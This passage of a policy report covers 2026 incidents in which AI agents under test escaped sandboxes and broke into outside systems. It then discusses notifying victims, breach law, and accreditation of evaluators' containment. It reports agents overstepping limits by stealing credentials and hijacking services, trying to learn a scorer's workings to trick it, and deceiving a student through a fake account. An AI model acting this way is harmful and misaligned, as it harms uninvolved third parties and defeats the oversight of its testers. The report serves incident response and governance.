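In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This gives OpenAI a little too much credit. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July, and the technical report treats that attack as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. Without that second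 attack, Hugging Face might have had to use the server name to trace the intruder on its own.

OpenAI had earlier chances to check what its agents had done on outside systems. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research had used exposed tokens to create a repository and run an application on Hugging Face. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over Artifactory, and OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, the next day. A search at that point for outside accounts the agents had used could have revealed the May activity in time to warn Hugging Face before the main attack. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July also gave any organisation that had recently run hacking agents good reason to check its logs that day.

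On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and said it would notify the services' owners directly. But the owner of a service is not always the one affected. The agents launched part of the attack from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. The customer lost control of the application, but Modal's own platform was intact. Notifying Modal would help the customer only if Modal passed the message on.

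### Months of silence at Anthropic

The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents happened in April, and the company found it about three months later. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress called the three-month gap troubling and asked for a complete timeline.

Anthropic moved fairly quickly once it knew, identifying the three incidents on a Friday and sending notices on the Monday, 27 July. But the models had taken credentials, and if any still worked, a message on the Friday would have let the owners cancel them before the weekend. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached at first had detected the intrusion. By September, it had notified all affected parties, including those in the January case.

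Lowenstein Sandler compares the OpenAI and Anthropic cases by who knew, and when. Anthropic looks better by that measure because it told the victims before going public, and they didn't have to find the intrusion themselves. But it looks much worse when the delay is counted from the event. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it 11 days after the attack began, while at least one of Anthropic's victims didn't learn that anything had happened until about three months later.

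Anthropic could not at first reach one of the affected organisations. Such warnings can be hard to deliver because an unexpected email saying that an AI has broken into your company looks like a scam. A tester can try the company's published security contact, then its telephone switchboard, its hosting provider or the national cyber response team. OpenAI could contact Hugging Face more easily because it was already a customer.

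The tester also has to decide who counts as affected. In July, Anthropic counted three organisations, only one of them from the Mythos 5 incident, although 15 outside systems had run that model's malicious package. The owners of the other systems should have been told too, even if they were security vendors that routinely examine hostile code. The research model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses, but a scan alone doesn't warrant a notice. Strangers scan internet addresses constantly, and thousands of notices would make the few that matter easy to miss. A sensible threshold is to notify people if the model got into their system, ran code on it, took or changed something, or tried to deceive them.

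### What GitHub and PyPI could do

AISI could see what its agents had posted on GitHub and which users they had approached. GitHub controlled the accounts and had a way to contact their owners. Lowenstein Sandler reports that GitHub suspended the account the agent had created. AISI and GitHub then worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had interacted with. AISI had to contact other affected parties itself because the agents had also sent people messages and files through a separate file-transfer service.

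Removing material protects people who have not seen it yet, but it can also destroy evidence that victims need, so the tester and the platform should save a copy first. OpenAI did this before it removed the files from the outside storage service.

Some affected parties are easy to miss. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the project's maintainer that the agent's code contained malware. The agent then tried to discredit the student in comments from a second fake account. The code did not target the student, who lost no data, but somebody owed the student an explanation of who was behind those comments. The agent was evidently still running when the student gave the warning, so the student, a volunteer reading code, probably recognised the attack before AISI did.

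PyPI, the registry where Mythos 5 published its package, could do less to reach people, because anyone can download from it without an account and it usually has no contact details for them. It had removed the package before anyone at Anthropic knew of the incident, and Anthropic later gave the PyPI team technical details of the attack. The package sent stolen data back to the model, so Anthropic's transcript was probably a better record of who had run it.

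### What data-breach law requires

Data-breach laws are the main laws that require anyone to tell individuals about an intrusion. They generally put that duty on the organisation that held the data, even if whoever operated the intruding AI model knows much more about what happened.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, responsible for reporting a breach of that data. Under Article 33, the controller must tell its data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the affected individuals without undue delay if the risk to them is high. A company that processes data on the controller's behalf must tell the controller about a breach. Britain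 has kept essentially the same rules.

Every US state has its own breach law. Most require a business that owns the data to inform the people concerned, and a business that stores data for others to inform the owner. State laws cover a narrower range of data than the GDPR. California's, for example, covers names combined with details such as Social Security numbers, and email addresses combined with passwords. Since January 2026, California businesses have generally had 30 days from discovering or being told of a breach to inform residents.

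Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of users of the company it attacked. Email addresses are personal data under the GDPR, so if the company had customers in the EU, it would have had to assess the risk and probably tell the data protection authority. It would have had to tell the users themselves only if the risk to them was high, for instance because the model had also taken their passwords. If it had customers in California, state law would not have required it to notify them about the loss of email addresses alone.

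The company could not have started any of this in April, because it did not know. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, treats a controller as aware once a third party gives it clear evidence of a breach. If Anthropic's message on 27 July contained such evidence, the 72 hours ran out on 30 July, the day Anthropic published its account. California's 30 days would have ended on 26 August. A vague notice causes legal as well as technical problems, because the company must investigate before it knows whether it has to notify anyone.

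The tester may have its own duty to notify people if it keeps the copied records. Article 14 of the GDPR generally requires an organisation that obtains personal data from a source other than the people concerned to tell them, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A transcript containing customers' addresses could fall under this rule if the GDPR applies to the tester, although no authority is known to have applied the rule to an AI test.

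Breach laws also leave out much of what happened in 2026. They cover personal data, so they don't require anyone to tell a company that a model copied its source code, or to tell a programmer that whoever was pressing them to approve a change was an AI agent. AISI contacted the people its agents had approached, although no breach law clearly required it to.

### Who is best placed to give notice?

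When a contractor builds the test, the developer should usually notify those affected. It has the transcript, and a victim is more likely to recognise its name than the contractor's. The contractor should supply the network logs, which can confirm when the model connected and from which address. Anthropic notified Irregular on the same day as the victims. Telling Irregular on the Friday would have given it the weekend to search its logs. The contractor should also notify any other customers that used the same faulty environment, because only it knows who they are.

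In a service-access test, the evaluator should notify those affected, as AISI did, because the evaluator has the fullest record and knows what the test allowed. The developer should confirm that the notice has gone out, and send it if the evaluator has not. If a platform can reach people the evaluator and developer cannot, the evaluator should write the message and ask the platform to deliver it.

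When an evaluator tests a model using downloaded weights, only the evaluator can tell those affected. The developer has no logs of the run, so it cannot find victims, confirm a victim's suspicions or correct the evaluator's account. If a hosting company serves the model, it may have kept some records, but it probably won't know what the model's commands did.

A victim of an open-weight model would also struggle to trace the attack to whoever ran the model. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions and still could not tell on 16 July whether the intruder was a closed model or an open-weight one. Knowing that it was Kimi K3, say, would not have helped much, since Moonshot could not have said who was running it. The better lead is the internet address the attack came from, which usually belongs to a cloud host. The host can forward a complaint to its customer even if it won't reveal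 the customer's name.

Evaluators of open-weight models can make this easier. They can save all transcripts, search them for outside contact after each run, and check them again when somebody reports an unexplained attack. They can also attach a name and contact address to the public records for their test machines, as many researchers who scan the internet already do. This label would not always work, because an agent can route its traffic through other people's services, as OpenAI's agents did. But the server name that Hugging Face found helped the two companies quickly confirm that they were dealing with the same attack.

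### What a useful notice contains

The recipient mainly needs to know what to shut down, what to repair and whom to warn. The 2026 incidents suggest that a notice should include:

- who is writing, and a way to check this through a public telephone number or website
- whether the model has stopped, and when its activity began and ended
- the addresses, accounts and false identities it used
- what it read, copied, changed or deleted
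- which credentials it obtained, so that the owner can cancel them immediately
- what it left behind, such as files or new accounts
- where copies of the data are now, and who can see them
- how it got in, sent through a secure channel if the flaw is still open
- what the sender doesn't yet know, and when it will write again.

It is easy to forget to tell victims where copies of their data are. OpenAI's agents put some of the private data they took into public Hugging Face repositories, partly in encrypted pieces. A victim that fixed only the original vulnerability could have left that data public.

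People and organisations should not have to agree to secrecy or give up legal claims to be told they were affected. OpenAI's new incident plan will specify who decides on "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". It would be safer to notify affected parties by default and require a named person to justify any exception.

### Prompt notice and incomplete facts

Early accounts of these incidents contained mistakes. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had to revise its post to clarify that the attack had not compromised Modal. Hugging Face also believed that the agents wanted the test's solutions, but METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents could already produce them. According to Forlini, they found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they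 could trick it.

Anthropic had the same trouble with its July account of why its models had attacked. It later said its preliminary analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose quickly.

These errors mostly concerned motives, causes and the role of other companies. A victim can cancel a stolen password without knowing why the model took it, so uncertainty about the cause is a good reason to delay a public explanation but not a private notice. The sender can report what the logs show, say what is still unclear, and avoid naming other companies as victims until they have confirmed it. The GDPR similarly lets a data controller give its supervisory authority information in stages.

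A very early warning could cause unnecessary alarm if the tester has misread a transcript. This risk is greatest when the only evidence is the model's output, which sometimes describes successes that did not happen. Checking that the target is real and that the connection went through should take hours rather than days.

### Should the victims be named?

A company may not want its customers to know that a model got into its systems by guessing a weak password. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to identify the companies its models had hacked. Anthropic also held back most of the transcripts to protect those companies. AISI named neither the student nor the software project in its August disclosure, but Reuters later identified both. Anonymity is hard to keep on a site like GitHub, where much of the evidence is public, so a tester shouldn't promise it.

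The victim should normally decide whether it is named publicly, because it will bear the embarrassment. But it must still meet any legal duty to tell its own customers, and its wish for privacy should not stop a tester from warning other people the model reached. Anonymity also benefits the tester, since outsiders cannot ask an unnamed company whether the published account is accurate. A tester can reduce this problem by giving the names to an independent investigator in confidence and publishing the dates and types of damage without the names. That would meet most of the congressional request for a timeline while letting the affected companies stay out of the news.

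## Should evaluators be accredited, and against what standard?

Under accreditation, a recognised body would examine an evaluator before a developer trusted it with a dangerous model, whereas lawsuits, official reports and notices to victims come after a model has reached somebody outside the test. Several standards and bills set out how to judge evaluators, but most cover only competence and independence. The documents that deal with containment are voluntary, and nobody checks evaluators against them.

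### How accreditation works

Accreditation requires a written standard, a body that assesses organisations against it, and a consequence for those that fail. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* describes accreditation as independent recognition that an organisation has the competence, impartiality and processes it needs for its work.

Assessors read an organisation's policies and watch its staff at work. AIUC-1, a private scheme, accredits firms to audit the security and reliability of AI agents. The audit firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation and will get full accreditation once it completes an audit with an assessor watching.

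An assessor could examine containment in the same way. Inside its sandbox, the evaluator would run a harmless program that tries to reach a public website and log in to a machine outside the task's scope. The assessor would record whether the network blocked the attempts, how soon the monitor raised an alert, and how long staff took to stop the run, because an evaluator with an excellent written policy could still fail this test.

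Under a licensing law, an evaluator that fails accreditation cannot do the work, while under a voluntary scheme it can carry on but may lose customers. A register that accepts everyone who applies isn't accreditation, because nobody can fail.

Accreditation visits can also be too infrequent to catch a containment failure. The international rules for accreditation bodies allow up to two years between visits, while the open connection in Irregular's environments went unnoticed for about six months. An assessor can confirm that an evaluator habitually tests its network, but the evaluator still has to test it before each run.

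### Standards for competence and independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators that includes METR and Transluce, wrote the AEF-1 standard to set minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The standard covers independence, access and transparency, which protect an evaluation from interference by the developer. An evaluator could meet all three conditions even if its sandbox had unrestricted internet access.

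ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, is much older, and national accreditation bodies assess laboratories against it. A laboratory must be impartial, employ competent staff, validate its methods and report how uncertain its results are. It must also check the products and services it buys, which would include a test network from an environment builder. But the standard covers a laboratory's surroundings mainly because they can spoil a result. An assessor would object to an open internet connection because the model could look up the answers, and might not consider that the model could attack someone else's systems. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs have a separate standard, ISO 35001, for the risk to people and the environment, but AI evaluators have no equivalent.

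ISO/IEC 42006 applies to firms that certify a company's AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures that govern the company's use of AI. Such a firm may never run a model, so the standard is less relevant here than its description as a standard for AI auditors suggests.

The EU's code of practice requires developers to use qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when a developer searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. An evaluator qualifies if it has expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security, and agrees to protect the developer's confidential information. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, notes that the code also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. "Information security"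 here mainly means keeping intruders away from the developer's secrets. An evaluator can do this well and still let a model out, as AISI did in July.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) says its purpose is to stop AI companies from grading their own homework. AVERI is a think tank and does not accredit anyone. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards.

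AVERI has proposed four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if somebody were trying to deceive the auditor. Such an audit could cover how well a developer contains its own tests. But the levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how well the auditor's own sandbox contains a model.

### Licences in American bills

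The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would create a licence for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before a House committee.

Supporters favour licensing because a law that prescribed particular tests would soon be out of date. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, King praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods as long as the government can revoke the licences of those whose work proves unreliable.

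An applicant for a verifier's licence would send the Commerce Department a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. An Under Secretary would grant the licence only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would revoke the licence if the verifier departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act.

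None of these conditions mentions the verifier's own sandbox. The Under Secretary could add containment through regulations, since the bill allows minimum requirements for assessments and other reasonably necessary rules. The licence would still not cover most of the tests that went wrong in 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. A firm that only ran a hacking test or built a network for one of these developers would not need a licence.

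The rule on subcontractors is better suited to the problem. A subcontractor would take on every obligation that applies to the verifier for the work it does, and the verifier would remain fully responsible. If the regulations included containment, an environment builder working for a verifier would have to meet the same standard, and neither firm could assume that the network was only the other's responsibility.

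The bill would also give licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits when a catastrophic risk materialises, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. A company that lost a few days' work to a misdirected agent could still sue, because the bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk is as high as California's. But a verifier whose own careless test caused a disaster on that scale could argue that it was immune. Congress should rule this out, since the immunity makes sense only for a verifier's judgement about somebody else's model. Anthropic (2026) proposed less protection than the bill in its June framework for federal legislation, under which compliance alone should not confer immunity from state-law claims.

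Anthropic's draft bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October, did not require evaluators to be licensed. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them.

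Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI argued that auditors under these rules would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. This is a serious problem for containment because live monitoring and separate checks of the network cost money, and a customer who just wants the audit finished gains nothing by paying for them. Fathom's competing verifiers would face the same temptation, but a licence sets a minimum standard they would have to meet.

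Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring developers to engage at least one "qualified independent evaluator", but the company's draft bill gave nobody the job of deciding who is qualified. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a response from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He said the draft translated the company's published ideas into legislative language but did not include everything Anthropic would like to see passed. After the draft was criticised, Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws and left some other issues to future proposals.

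Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act by including ways to handle containment failure. But under the draft, no outsider would check an evaluator's sandbox before a test. Anthropic already requires its testing partners to use a sealed sandbox and a live monitor, so it evidently thinks evaluators can meet a containment standard.

Demand for evaluators may grow before there is an agreed standard for qualifying them. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months.

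### Guidance on containment

*Securing AI testing environments*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate on 12 November 2026, is the closest existing document to a containment standard. It covers tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with reduced safeguards. It is primarily for the senior people who authorise tests, which is sensible because engineers rarely have the authority to delay one. It recommends threat modelling (working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access) and also covers incident planning and human oversight.

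Somebody would have to rewrite each recommendation in the guidance as a testable requirement before an accreditation body could use it. For example, "limit permissions" is too vague for an assessor to pass or fail, but it could become a requirement that every credential expire within 24 hours and give access only to machines on a written list. Somebody would also have to update the figures as models improve.

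AISI published technical guidance in October. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, says it addresses gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate advanced models. The controls that AISI announced for its own tests on 1 October are more directly relevant to a containment standard. AISI, a government body, has already put them into practice, so other evaluators can hardly dismiss them as theoretical.

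The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES, the international network, is written for outside evaluators but is mostly about measurement. NAAIMES puts tests of agents outside its scope and refers readers elsewhere for advice on configuring sandboxes. It recommends turning off internet access where the test doesn't need it, but to stop models from cheating rather than to contain them. Its advice to begin with small runs, document whether the safeguards are on, and keep full logs, including the model's interactions with its environment, would also help with containment. The AI Security Institute reports that the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

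| Candidate | Competence and independence | Containment by the evaluator | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Independence, access and transparency | No | No accreditation body is known to |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Yes | Only where it affects the results | National accreditation bodies |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Yes, for auditors of management systems | No | National accreditation bodies |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with protection for the developer's secrets | No | The developer, subject to questions from the AI Office |
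| AVERI's assurance levels | How deep and reliable an audit is | No | Nobody yet |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Only if regulations add it | US Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators certify themselves | Some provision for containment failure, but no standard for evaluators | Nobody beforehand |
| Australian guidance | Not its main subject | Yes | Nobody |
| International network's guidance | Competence | A little, mainly to prevent cheating | Nobody |

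The simplest way to fill the gap would be to add a containment module to a standard that already has assessors. ISO/IEC 17025 is a good candidate because accreditation under it covers only particular kinds of test. An evaluator accredited for question-and-answer tests could need a separate assessment before running hacking tests with the safeguards off.

### How banks choose the people who attack them

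Banks have faced a similar problem for years, because they pay outsiders to break into their computers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, a realistic attack on their live systems, at least every three years.

DORA requires outside testers to be reputable and technically expert. They must be certified by an accreditation body in an EU country or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. They must also provide independent assurance or an audit report showing that they manage the risks of the test properly, and carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. More detailed rules require the leader of the attacking team to have at least five years' experience.

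As well as the testers, a public authority and the bank have duties. The authority approves the exact scope of the test, and the bank must control the risk to its data and services. In the AI tests of 2026, no authority approved the scope, and AISI approved the scope of its own tests.

DORA's conditions come closer to a containment standard than most of the AI schemes do, because testers must show that they can run a dangerous test safely. The conditions would need adapting, because a bank agrees to the attack and can negotiate compensation in advance, but the companies that Claude entered had not agreed to any test. Human testers will also normally stop when they realise they have broken into the wrong company, but Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after accepting that its target was real.

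An insurance rule for AI tests should therefore require policies to pay third parties who are harmed and to cover tests run with the safeguards off. Insurance would also add scrutiny, because an insurer that may have to pay for a break-in has good reason to ask who checked the network and can charge more if the answer is unconvincing.

Insurers have little experience of such claims, so early policies may be expensive or unavailable. A strict insurance requirement could then stop testing altogether. Regulators could start by requiring insurance only for the most dangerous tests and letting the developer pay for it. DORA lets testers choose between certification and a code of conduct, and that choice is also worth copying while few assessors understand AI agents.

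### Would accreditation shut out small or critical evaluators?

An accreditation assessment costs roughly the same whether the evaluator has five employees or 500. The cost could stop a university group from testing the models it wants to criticise, while a large consultancy can pass it on to its clients. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises an argument by Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, that outside evaluators can bring more depth, breadth and independence than companies that write and grade their own tests. A scheme that left only three or four approved firms would lose much of that breadth.

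The best reply is to match the requirements to the danger of the test. The tiers below are one possible version.

| Kind of test | Example | What the evaluator would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model can only produce text | A researcher asks a chatbot thousands of questions | Nothing |
| The model can act inside a closed network, with its filters on | A coding benchmark in an offline sandbox | A published checklist that the evaluator completes itself |
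| A model capable of serious attacks can act with its safeguards off, or has any internet access | A hacking exercise on a cyber range | Accreditation for containment, including a live drill, and insurance |

Most academic research would fall into the first two tiers. Somebody has to decide which models are "capable of serious attacks", and update that decision as models change. The tier should therefore depend on the most capable model in the test, and the evaluator should reassess it for every new model. AISI failed to reassess its internet access in this way.

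A small evaluator also doesn't need its own network. An accreditation body could approve a cyber range and its operator, and a university group could then use that range with its own questions and methods. The operator would handle the network limits and the emergency stop but would not control the group's conclusions. Groups that prefer to build their own range can start from free designs. AISI has published a playbook on evaluation infrastructure for users from single researchers to whole organisations.

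An evaluator that criticises developers may worry less about the cost than about who grants the licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who grants licences, and an administration friendly to a developer might find fault with a critic's methods. Containment leaves less room for this, because a sandbox either blocks a connection or doesn't. A scheme could lower the risk further by requiring written reasons for a refusal and allowing an appeal to someone outside the department.

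### Could developers capture the scheme?

Developers could gain influence over accreditation by helping to write the standard, paying the evaluators and choosing among them. They already have much of the practical knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published a report on how its member firms use outside assessments. A public standard-setter should draw on that experience, but a standard that simply copied the firms' practices would reflect what developers find convenient.

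Evaluators' financial dependence on developers is the more persistent problem. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to report their funding and audit themselves for conflicts of interest, and a government watchdog would report each year on whether they were independent. These rules would catch a verifier that owned shares in a developer, but would do less about one that stayed lenient to get its contract renewed. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund for assessments, so that no evaluator depends on a single customer. It proposes that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, which would give the industry too much say unless outsiders controlled the grants. The fund could also pay small evaluators' accreditation and insurance costs.

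Capture is easier to detect in containment than in judgements about risk. If a verifier says that a developer has reduced the chance of a catastrophe to an acceptable level, years may pass before anyone can show that it was wrong, whereas an accreditation body can inspect a sandbox at any time without warning. A developer may also welcome a lenient report on its model, but it does not want the bad publicity of the model breaking into a third party's database. Developers are therefore more likely to push for strong containment than for harsh evaluations, and public bodies can more safely borrow from them on containment than on evaluation.

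### Evaluators who download the weights

Accreditation works best when evaluators need the developer's permission to access a model, because the developer can refuse anyone who isn't accredited. Open-weight models can be downloaded without permission, so Frontier Security could have run its test of Kimi K3 without accreditation, regardless of what Moonshot or the American government thought of its sandbox.

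A law could require accreditation for anyone who tests a dangerous model on a networked machine, but it would be hard to define and enforce. A company that uses an unfiltered open-weight model to look for security holes in its own software is doing nearly the same thing as an evaluator. The law would either cover such companies unintentionally or leave a loophole that any evaluator could use.

Other organisations could put some pressure on these evaluators to become accredited. Very large models need rented hardware, so a cloud host could require accreditation before it allows unfiltered hacking tests. The owner of a cyber range could do the same. Government departments could decline to buy or rely on results from unaccredited evaluators, which would matter to a startup that publishes tests to win customers. None of this would stop a careless hobbyist with a smaller model. Safe default settings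 in free testing software will probably prevent more accidents in that group than accreditation would.

### Would it have stopped a failure like AISI's?

AISI had expert staff, public funding and no commercial stake in the models it tested. Before July 2026 it would probably have passed any assessment of competence and independence, but its agents would still have reached GitHub. Accreditation by that standard could have made matters worse by giving everyone involved more confidence in AISI's arrangements.

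A containment standard would have had a better chance of catching the problem. An assessor using the Australian guidance would have asked why the agents had open internet access and who was watching them, and AISI would have had to defend a decision it had not revisited. But the assessor might have accepted AISI's explanation, especially before the Hugging Face incident, when few people expected a model to deceive strangers to finish an exercise. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. Similarly, a sandbox that contained one model may not contain a stronger one, so an accreditation should lapse, or at least be rechecked, when the evaluator moves to a much more capable generation of models.

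Government institutes should not be exempt from accreditation. British police forces already seek accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 for much of their forensic work, so it would not be unusual for an outside body to assess a public laboratory. The assessor could use the harmless program described earlier, so an institute would not have to reveal its secret tests.

The body that accredits evaluators has to be competent too. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would license verifiers. People who understand both AI agents and network security are scarce, and an underfunded office would probably just check documents, which would be a poor test of containment.

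### Recognising another country's accreditation

An evaluator that works with developers in several countries should not have to pass the same assessment in each. Accreditation bodies in other fields solved this problem long ago by inspecting one another against a common standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Those that pass accept each other's accreditations. TRECCERT, a certification firm, describes America's ANSI National Accreditation Board as a full signatory to the arrangements run by the Global Accreditation Cooperation. China's national accreditation body joined the arrangements that preceded these. Accreditation therefore reaches further than the network of government AI institutes, which does not include China.

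The system could cover containment once there is a standard to assess evaluators against. Governments that already write security advice together could draft it. The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and the Australian guidance on testing complements it. Mutual recognition would require more than a shared document, because each country can still apply the document differently and nobody has agreed to accept anyone else's findings.

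Under DORA, once a bank completes its test, the authority issues an attestation so that regulators in other EU countries can accept the result instead of ordering another test. The attestation covers only that test, but an AI evaluator would need recognition that covers its working practices, and each country should be free to suspend that recognition after an incident.

Each country would have to set some conditions itself. A government may insist on security clearances before it lets an evaluator see a model's most dangerous abilities, and it is unlikely to accept a rival's word about who is trustworthy. Countries could more easily accept each other's assessments of containment. If an assessor in Singapore has confirmed that an evaluator's network is closed, its monitor works and its staff can stop a run within a minute, an American developer has little reason to pay for the same inspection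 again. The developer would still have to check the connection on the day of the test.
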